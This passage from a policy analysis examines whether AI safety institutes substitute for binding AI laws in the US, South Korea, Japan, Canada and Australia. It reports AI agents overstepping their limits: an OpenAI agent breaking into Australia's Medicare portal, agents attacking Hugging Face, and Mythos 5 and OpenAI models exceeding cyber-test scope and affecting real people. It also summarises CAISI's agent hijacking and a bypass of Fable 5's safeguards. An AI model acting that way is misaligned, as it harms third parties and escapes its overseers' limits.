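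The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. The bill's text gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits, but its section on state laws contains no delay. If a court read that section as taking effect at once, California could not enforce its duty to publish a framework, and the federal duty would not apply for up to a year. The clause bars "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue that its existing law is not new, though the sponsors' summary suggests they would disagree.

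In exchange, the states would get stronger federal controls on developers than in June. If the secretary of commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend or restrict the developer's work on it, its release or the company's own use of it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order on a new finding of risk. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. None of the three state laws contains comparable powers or penalties.

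The bill also shows how a law of this kind would use an institute's work. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them and attach the result before making the finding that supports a final order. Good methods would make an order easier to defend in court. But if none had been published, the department would not have to prepare an assessment, which could give it a reason not to publish any.

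The bill sets a vaguer standard for outside auditors. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed auditor to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model expected to bring great medical advances could therefore pass with more risk than a less useful one, and the auditor would have to put some value on both the benefits and the risk.

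The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing role intended for CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up that office. It adds that the under secretary could raise, but not lower, the computing threshold that brings a model under the law. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so such models could fall below the threshold and outside the law. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the new bill also has none of the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

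ARI says the FRONTIER Act improves on a prior proposal but needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). In September, LegiScan listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

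### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published a plan two days before the June draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces most of it with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. OpenAI proposed that Congress enact the shared core of the three state laws as federal law, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would also build up CAISI and, once CAISI had the staff and expertise, require the most capable models to undergo its tests before release. With that framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

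CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Khan's main criticism is that such a test binds companies only if CAISI finishes it by the deadline, after which permission is automatic. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has enough specialists to test two models at a time. If three companies submit models in the same week, the third is released untested, and it may be the most dangerous. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She also thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the audits themselves, perhaps sooner than a new industry of private assessors could.

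Her strongest warning is that preemption could take effect before federal testing is ready. Congress can preempt state law with one sentence, but developing test methods and qualified auditors takes years. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If the June draft's auditing rules had taken that long, the three-year preemption would have expired before they were ready.

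Critics of institutes suspect that companies offer voluntary testing to avoid a law. OpenAI, however, asked for compulsory tests and enforceable federal duties, which went well beyond what the White House wanted. In return, it wanted an end to state laws on frontier AI, and its proposal left the final decision on release with the company. Other developers might not have asked for the same deal. Khan notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

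### Strengthening CAISI without preemption

Congress doesn't have to override state law to strengthen CAISI. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a separate Obernolte bill that would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

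An authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The exchange in the June draft is therefore less even than it looks. States would lose their powers as soon as the preemption took effect, but a later Congress could withhold the federal tester's funding without repealing anything.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, moved towards compulsory testing over the year. She first co-sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law and have it set voluntary standards. On 7 October she published a framework under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026),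 an aide said that security agencies might test whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might be better at spotting AI agents that deceive their operators.

Cantwell did not specify penalties, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal ones as possibilities. Without penalties, her standards would have little more force than NIST's existing guidance. Cantwell was not part of the talks on a bill that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was preparing. The commerce committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork of state laws".

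In September, Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so the Senate was considering much the same exchange as the House. This was the background to the letter that ARI and 19 other organisations sent to Senate leaders two days later.

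### The White House turns to testing

President Trump's administration opposed state AI laws well before it took much interest in testing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt them. The action plan did favour better evaluation of models, but on a voluntary basis.

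In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be. The order Trump signed in early June set up a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government access to a model before release. It does not require them to obtain a licence. Meanwhile, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests by agreement.

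Within weeks the government put pressure on two AI companies to restrict access to their models, without a licensing law. The export directive of 12 June, which made Anthropic withdraw foreign access to Fable, also covered Mythos and applied to all non-US citizens. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

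OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went along with the request. He told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The executive order did not require this approval. But Lutnick's department had just issued the directive against Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to think it might face similar action if it refused.

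The export directive was a binding order under existing powers, while OpenAI received a request. Together, the two cases support Araujo and colleagues' suggestion that companies cooperate with testers partly because governments can impose harsher measures. British ministers hint at a future law, which companies may doubt will ever pass. The American government already had the power to issue a binding order and used it before making its request to OpenAI.

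This kind of pressure can stop a dangerous release faster than a new statute could, but it also leaves the rules unclear. CBS News reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September. A developer outside the talks could not know what standard its model would face, legislators could not copy the framework's methods into a bill, and outsiders could not tell whether officials were treating rival companies alike.

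Companies may therefore want a statute for their own protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing a provisional suspension could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days and justify the order with evidence. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, which might include a request like the one to OpenAI. An export directive might fall outside the rule if the government said it was protecting American technology from foreigners. Still, the bill would limit the president's powers as well as companies' freedom, which may be one reason for a White House to prefer voluntary arrangements.

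### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

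The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They can start by checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, but they'll have no common minimum to hold it to until the standards appear.

The table compares the Accord and the June order with the laws and proposals that cover similar ground.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside check on developers | Stopping a model | State frontier laws |
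|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | In statute | Developers disclose whether they used one | No shutdown duty | Remain |
| SB 315 | In statute | Compulsory | No shutdown duty | Remains |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Attorneys general can seek injunctions | Suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in September | Annual audits, plus licensed auditors for the largest developers | Commerce can suspend it | Overridden in three areas, with no expiry |
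| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | CAISI tests and outside audits | CAISI can only recommend changes | Overridden once the federal framework exists |
| June order and Accord | Voluntary | Government review and auditors the companies hire | No formal power | Remain |

The Accord adopts the outside audit, an important part of the FRONTIER Act, but not the Act's penalties or its licensing of auditors. It therefore functions as a substitute for federal law. It might also help a later statute, because auditors with a year's experience at the six companies would do the job better once audits became compulsory.

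### Substitute or bargain

Federal testing has not yet displaced any of the three state laws. The administration began its campaign against state regulation before it set up the voluntary review, so the review cannot have caused the campaign.

Testing matters more as a concession by those who want to preempt state laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After that vote, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return. The June draft included a stronger CAISI and compulsory audits, and the FRONTIER Act added a power to suspend models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the two sponsors' argument that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, and the text reads like the result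 of such a negotiation.

In Congress, then, "bargain" is the better description. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Commerce Department could staff it, Americans would have a binding federal law with the power to stop models, which no state has given itself. In exchange, states would lose the freedom to add duties in those areas. Someone who thinks Congress will keep its law up to date should probably accept that trade. Carson doesn't expect Congress to do so, and the long wait for any federal AI statute is a good argument for his view.

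The bargain could still turn into substitution if Congress preempted the states and then failed to fund the new office, or left the rules on auditors unfinished for years. A simple safeguard would be to keep each state law in force until the matching federal duty applied. OpenAI's blueprint puts preemption after the federal framework, so the company would have little basis for objecting to the principle, though it might dispute when the framework was complete.

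The voluntary track is closer to what critics of institutes describe. A senator who dislikes mandatory audits can now say that six companies are hiring auditors anyway. If congressional leaders used the Accord to justify dropping the audit requirement from a bill but kept its preemption clause, testing would have served as a political substitute for regulation in the strict sense. The same would be true if they attached preemption to the House science committee's CAISI bill, which places no comparable duties on developers.

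November's elections may have made both outcomes less likely. Writing in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* on 7 December, Athena Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats who objected to the June draft would have more say over its successor and could hold out for a law that let states go further.

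## Institutes and legislation in South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia

Britain and the United States founded the first two institutes, and American companies build most frontier models, so neither country is a typical case. South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia are closer to typical. Each set up an institute between early 2024 and mid-2026 and was working on an AI law at around the same time. If institutes hold back legislation, these countries should have legislated late or weakly.

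The four countries' records on AI legislation differ widely. South Korea passed an AI law with penalties a month after its institute opened, while Japan passed one without penalties 16 months after its own opened. Canada's AI bill lapsed eight weeks after its institute began. Australia shelved its plans for binding rules a week after announcing an institute, then returned to the idea when it learned that an AI agent had broken into a government health portal.

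### South Korea wrote its institute into the law

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced an AI safety institute in May 2024, during the Seoul summit. "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society," he said, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. The institute opened on 27 November to lead the country's research on dangers such as AI misuse and loss of control over AI, The Korea Times (2024) reported.

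The National Assembly was then considering the AI Basic Act. On the institute's opening day, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters he hoped the Assembly would pass the bill and that it would be compatible with the EU AI Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The Assembly passed it in late December. The Act gives the institute a legal basis, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the institute's role as overseeing assessments of safety and trust.

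Of the four countries, South Korea most clearly designed its law and its institute together. Kim's remark is also weak evidence against the worry that institute staff will keep quiet about legislation to stay on good terms with companies. It is weak because Kim spoke on the institute's first day, when it had little access to models to lose, and was endorsing a bill that the science ministry would later administer.

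South Korea's institute opened only a month before the bill passed, so it could hardly have produced a finding that changed the text. The timing doesn't support the view that legislators need an institute to tell them what to write. If the institute's work improves the Act, it will do so through enforcement.

Enforcement has been gentle so far. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company that fails to label AI-generated content can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to PYMNTS, a payments news site, citing Reuters. Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill* gives a maximum of 3 million won but converts it to about $20,000, so its won figure is probably missing a zero. Refusing a government inspection can also lead to a fine, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's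 AI Basic Act* (2026). A fine that small might not deter a large developer with something to hide. The draft Great American AI Act would have allowed fines almost 50 times as large for each day of a violation.

The science ministry is deferring most investigations and penalties, including these fines, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration. The first fine outside those cases can therefore come no earlier than January 2027, about 26 months after the institute opened. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article from an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government added the word "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, the main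 body overseeing the law.

The ministry's stated aim was to reduce the initial burden on businesses, a reason that would apply equally well in a country with no institute. If an institute had led South Korea to soften its law, the ministry might instead have argued that testing already addressed the risks.

The Act also gives the institute less authority than its legal status suggests. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, called for an amendment to let the institute evaluate systems after companies have deployed them, monitor failures and publish its findings. It also proposed replacing the law's self-assessments and risk reports with measurable outcomes set by each ministry. The bargain in Congress similarly combined a stronger testing body with limits on other rules, but ITIF's proposal would have changed the form of the duties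 and kept them binding.

### Japan's law has no penalties

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023 (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, 2024). It opened inside a government IT agency on 14 February 2024 to study how to evaluate the safety of AI (Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

The government sent an AI bill to parliament a year later, and it became law in June 2025 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The law promotes AI research and use and expects companies to cooperate with government policy, but it falls short of binding regulation because it sets no penalties for companies that don't.

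Japan preferred voluntary rules before it had an institute. In October 2023 the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Two months later Kishida announced the institute, which describes its objective as supporting the efforts of the public and private sectors. Critics would expect a weak law to follow an institute, but Japan's existing preference for cooperation probably produced both.

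The institute could still have reinforced that preference, but the dates alone don't show that it did. That would take evidence that officials considered penalties for the 2025 law and decided that the institute made them unnecessary.

### Canada's bill was older than its institute

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy. The act would have regulated high-impact AI systems, with fines and criminal penalties. The government first promised an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget, and François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched it in Montréal on 12 November. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) called it "a centrepiece" of the country's commitment to safe AI.

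The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and the governor general, on his advice, ended the parliamentary session. Every other government bill that had not yet passed also lapsed. The AI bill had been introduced almost 31 months earlier, and the institute had existed for less than two months.

The institute was too new to explain why Parliament had not passed the bill in 2022 or 2023, though it might have made the bill seem less urgent near the end. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), prepared in late November, gave Champagne, the minister, an answer for MPs on how the institute would help with the risks of AI. But even a minister who wanted the bill could not have saved it once the session ended.

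The institute may have mattered more after the bill died. In March 2025, the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed to the institute and to a voluntary code of conduct with 46 signatories. Both were functional substitutes for the bill, but they would be political substitutes only if they kept a later government from introducing another one.

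### Australia offered an institute and shelved its guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed binding rules for AI. The Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* summarises the plan, which included a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory "guardrails" to reduce harm at each stage of a system's life, and several options for enforcing them. The government published a voluntary standard alongside the proposal.

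On 25 November 2025 Australia's new industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced an AI safety institute. A week later the government released its National AI Plan, which contained no mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that this gave business what it wanted.

Of the four governments, Australia's came closest to presenting an institute as the alternative to a law. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, says existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and continues: "To support this approach, the government is establishing an AI Safety Institute". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that Australia would build on its existing laws "rather than" create the guardrails,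 and would use the institute to monitor and test AI.

The ministers were nevertheless more careful than Sunak had been in 2023. They chose to rely on existing law rather than new law, with the institute helping regulators to apply it. The chapter added that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. Ayres and Charlton also said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would "advise where updates to legislation might be needed". Its stated role therefore included finding gaps in the law, although its announcement made it easier for the government to leave a gap unfilled.

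It is doubtful that the institute caused the retreat, since it did not yet exist and ministers could draw only on its announcement. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had also given them another reason in August 2025, when it recommended against mandatory guardrails to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*.

Concern about investment probably mattered too, though Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, denied it. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, he answered "No" when Gilbert asked whether the government was taking a soft approach to avoid scaring investors. Seven months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that trying to legislate for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether".

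### How Australia came back to binding rules

Albanese (2026) gave that warning in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech on 15 July 2026. He also promised national AI standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", and planned to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. An OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not yet know, so the breach cannot explain the speech.

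The July plan was also much narrower than it sounded. When Patricia Karvelas of the broadcaster ABC asked Ayres whether Husic had been right all along, Ayres replied that the standards were for large data centres (Minister for Industry and Innovation, *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*). According to *AI in Australia's interests*, a press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, developers would have to underwrite their own power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. These rules would bind AI companies but would not require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous.

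The institute had barely started. Fraser (2026), writing on 22 July, described the recent appointment of its general manager as a milestone. Almost eight months after announcing the institute, Australia had neither the guardrails nor much of the testing capacity that was supposed to help regulators manage without them. This delay is a drawback of relying on an institute, and it is not visible from announcement dates alone.

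OpenAI told the government about the breach in September. By 25 September ministers were considering a duty on AI companies to report security breaches by their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). They went further on 10 November, promising a dedicated AI safety regulator, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks.

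The government also said it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One was to consider changes to criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models.

If Parliament passes this plan, the institute that ministers offered alongside existing law will become part of a new law. An incident prompted that change, and the institute's findings do not appear to have contributed. But because the institute already existed, ministers could immediately name it as the new regulator's tester. It is unclear whether the institute is ready. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about the skilled people needed for the testing: "Where are those people in the plan?"

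It is unclear whether the earlier retreat left Australia more exposed, because Husic's guardrails were for high-risk AI and might not have covered OpenAI's agent. But if there had been a legal duty to report incidents in June, OpenAI would have had a strong reason not to wait until September.

### The dates side by side

The table compares these four countries with Britain and the EU, whose AI Office takes the place of an institute. The last column shows the number of months from an institute's opening to the passage of an AI law.

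| Place | Institute announced | Institute opened | AI law or bill | Penalties | Months to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Already before parliament when the institute opened; passed December 2024; in force 22 January 2026 | Fines up to 30 million won, mostly deferred for at least a year | 1 |
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Proposed February 2025; law in June 2025 | None | 16 |
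| Canada | April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Proposed June 2022; lapsed 6 January 2025 | Fines and criminal penalties proposed | Bill lapsed after 2 |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | By July 2026 | Guardrails proposed September 2024 and shelved December 2025; new bill due early 2027 | Promised | Not yet passed |
| Britain | October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Bill promised July 2024, never introduced | None | No frontier AI law after 37 |
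| European Union | January 2024 | February 2024 | Proposed April 2021; passed March 2024; in force August 2024 | Fines and a power to withdraw models | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Critics think that announcing an institute can relieve pressure for a law, so they might count from the announcement, which gives South Korea seven months and Japan 18. One could also count to the date a law begins to affect companies. This raises South Korea's figure from one month to 14, or to at least 26 if an ordinary fine is the test. In the EU, the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025), 17 months after Parliament's vote.

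### Why the table cannot settle the question

Every government in the table has an institute, so the table shows only that an institute can coexist with a strong law, a weak law or none. Testing whether institutes delay laws would require comparing these governments with similar ones that chose not to set one up, but most of the obvious candidates belong to the international network.

There are also too few cases to draw a conclusion. Of the six governments in the table, only South Korea and the EU have turned their proposals into laws with penalties. If each government had an even chance of passing such a law, with or without an institute, four or more of the six would fail to pass one about 34% of the time, so this count could easily arise by chance. The number without such a law would also fall from four to three if Australia passed its bill next year.

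The shortest gaps between an institute opening and a law passing are the least informative, because they mostly reflect earlier progress on the bill. The EU had proposed its Act more than two years before any AI safety institute opened, and the Korean bill was already before the Assembly when Kim gave his interview. Both laws were close to passing when the institutes opened, so a gap of one month is weak evidence that the institute affected the law. Canada's bill also predated its institute, but it failed. Japan's government was the only one to open its institute first, then propose a law and pass it.

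Other factors can also lead a government to create both an institute and a law, or an institute alone. Alarm about advanced AI encouraged governments to create both. South Korea set up its institute as a follow-up to the Seoul summit, and the same concern made its AI bill easier to justify. This shared cause would make institutes appear to help legislation even if they had no effect on it. A desire for investment would similarly make institutes appear to block legislation, because a government that fears scaring off companies will like an institute and dislike a strict law. Australia in 2025 fits that description.

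Incidents explain some of the timing of regulation better than institutes do. Australian ministers promised a regulator about two months after they learned of the Medicare breach, and British ministers announced their cyber amendments about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both governments had institutes before and after these incidents, so the institutes cannot account for the change.

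Officials' words and actions when they dropped or weakened a particular bill are better evidence than the length of any gap. Among these four countries, Australia's decision of December 2025 is the critics' strongest example, because the government announced an institute and shelved its guardrails within a week, and its plan connected the institute with the decision to rely on existing law. The example is much weaker if ministers already had grounds not to legislate, as the Productivity Commission's advice three months earlier suggests.

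## What voluntary testing can and cannot achieve

When ministers delay a law because an institute already tests models, they are relying on the institute to do some of a regulator's work. A regulator has to get access to the product, get faults corrected, tell people what it has found and sometimes keep the product off the market. Institutes without legal powers have done best at getting faults corrected. They have usually had access to models, but Britain's institute lost its access at short notice in September 2026.

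### What a developer agrees to

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and normally cannot be enforced in court. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

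NIST did not announce a definition of a major model or a minimum testing time. A developer could reasonably call an update minor and not submit it, although even small changes can undo a model's safeguards. Testers also need time to achieve a model's best performance. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one model's cyber score, which is longer than a three-day test would allow.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older partnerships continued under updated memoranda. CAISI had renegotiated them to follow the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A new administration can therefore change the terms of voluntary testing without Congress's approval, though more companies joined under this one.

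Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says that the May agreements allow developers to give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need such a version because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to explain it to an attacker who gets past the safeguards. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently provide one. The agreements also allow experts from other agencies to join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on AI and national security. These experts can work in classified settings, presumably with questions that the government would not want a company to see.

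CAISI shares its findings with the developer to encourage what the agreements call "voluntary product improvements", but the developer decides whether to make any. Both sides have reasons for secrecy, since the company is showing an unreleased product and the government may be using classified knowledge. Outsiders must therefore rely on what the two choose to publish.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month if they all came after the first agreements. The total is weak evidence of how well the agreements work, because CAISI needs no consent to test a model that anyone can download. It has published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI's total also can't be compared with the British figure of more than 30 systems by December 2025, since one system can go through several evaluations.

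### Faults that developers fixed

In the best-documented success, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of other safeguards. CAISI's researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the background information an agent relies on, and took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account.

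A regulator with the power to fine OpenAI could hardly have got the flaws fixed faster. The engineers knew the product well but at first misjudged how dangerous the flaws were, which is a better argument for outside testing than any count of evaluations.

From May to August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI models without guardrails and non-public prototypes of its safeguards. The institute's staff looked each week for ways to get help with biological weapons out of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes itself as one of the first companies to enter into voluntary agreements of this kind. NIST credits its own and UK AISI's testing with "concrete security improvements" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

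These accounts come from developers and governments, and both want the arrangement to look useful. A company is also more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it chose not to fix. The "dozens" of flaws found could range from small bugs to serious vulnerabilities, and the count doesn't show how many were fixed.

OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to repair ChatGPT Agent, since few customers would keep using an agent that strangers could take over. Developers have less incentive to make a voluntary repair when it makes a product worse or delays its launch. There seems to be no public case of a developer postponing a release because of an institute's finding. The clearest example of a repair that made a product worse is from June 2026, when Anthropic added a filter to its model Fable 5 that also blocks some harmless coding requests, but the model was under a government ban at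 the time.

### How a model came off the market in June 2026

It took a government ban to stop a model that its developer wanted to sell. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department issued its export directive on 12 June. Anthropic said this forced it to take Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline for everyone, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

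So a company made the finding, and export controls gave the government the power to act on it. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic provided for testing before release, but whatever testing took place had not led anyone in government to object.

CAISI became important once the models were offline. Anthropic trained the new filter to recognise the technique that Amazon had reported, and the filter blocked more than 99% of attempts. CAISI tested and approved it before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Miami Herald. CAISI had no power to approve anything, but for about two weeks it in effect decided when a model could return to the market, because another part of the Commerce Department had issued a binding order.

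The order itself may have been a mistake. During the ban, the government and Anthropic investigated how much Fable 5 had added to what attackers could already do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same software flaws. Every model tested, including some much smaller ones, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the ban had a factual basis. However, Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns for the ban.

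Testing institutes routinely compare new models with older ones. The government had the power to stop the model and an institute able to judge whether it should, but it stopped the model first and consulted the institute afterwards. Had officials asked CAISI for that comparison before they acted, they might have chosen a narrower measure, such as requiring the filter but leaving the model on sale. A statute could require officials to request such a comparison before acting.

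After the administration made its request to OpenAI the same month, the company at first gave only about 20 approved customers access to GPT-5.6, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft federal AI law, complained: "No law. No process. No oversight."

A voluntary agreement did not hold back the model in either case. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer and, if the developer disagrees, tell someone with legal powers. CAISI can go to the commerce secretary. UK AISI has no such official to go to, since the British business committee lists a power to halt deployment among the gaps.

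### What developers and institutes disclose

UK AISI's own cyber tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. The institute had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a standard exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

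OpenAI says that UK AISI told it on 3 August that OpenAI's models, too, had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. The institute published its report the next day. Anthropic published its own investigation in October, alongside an independent report.

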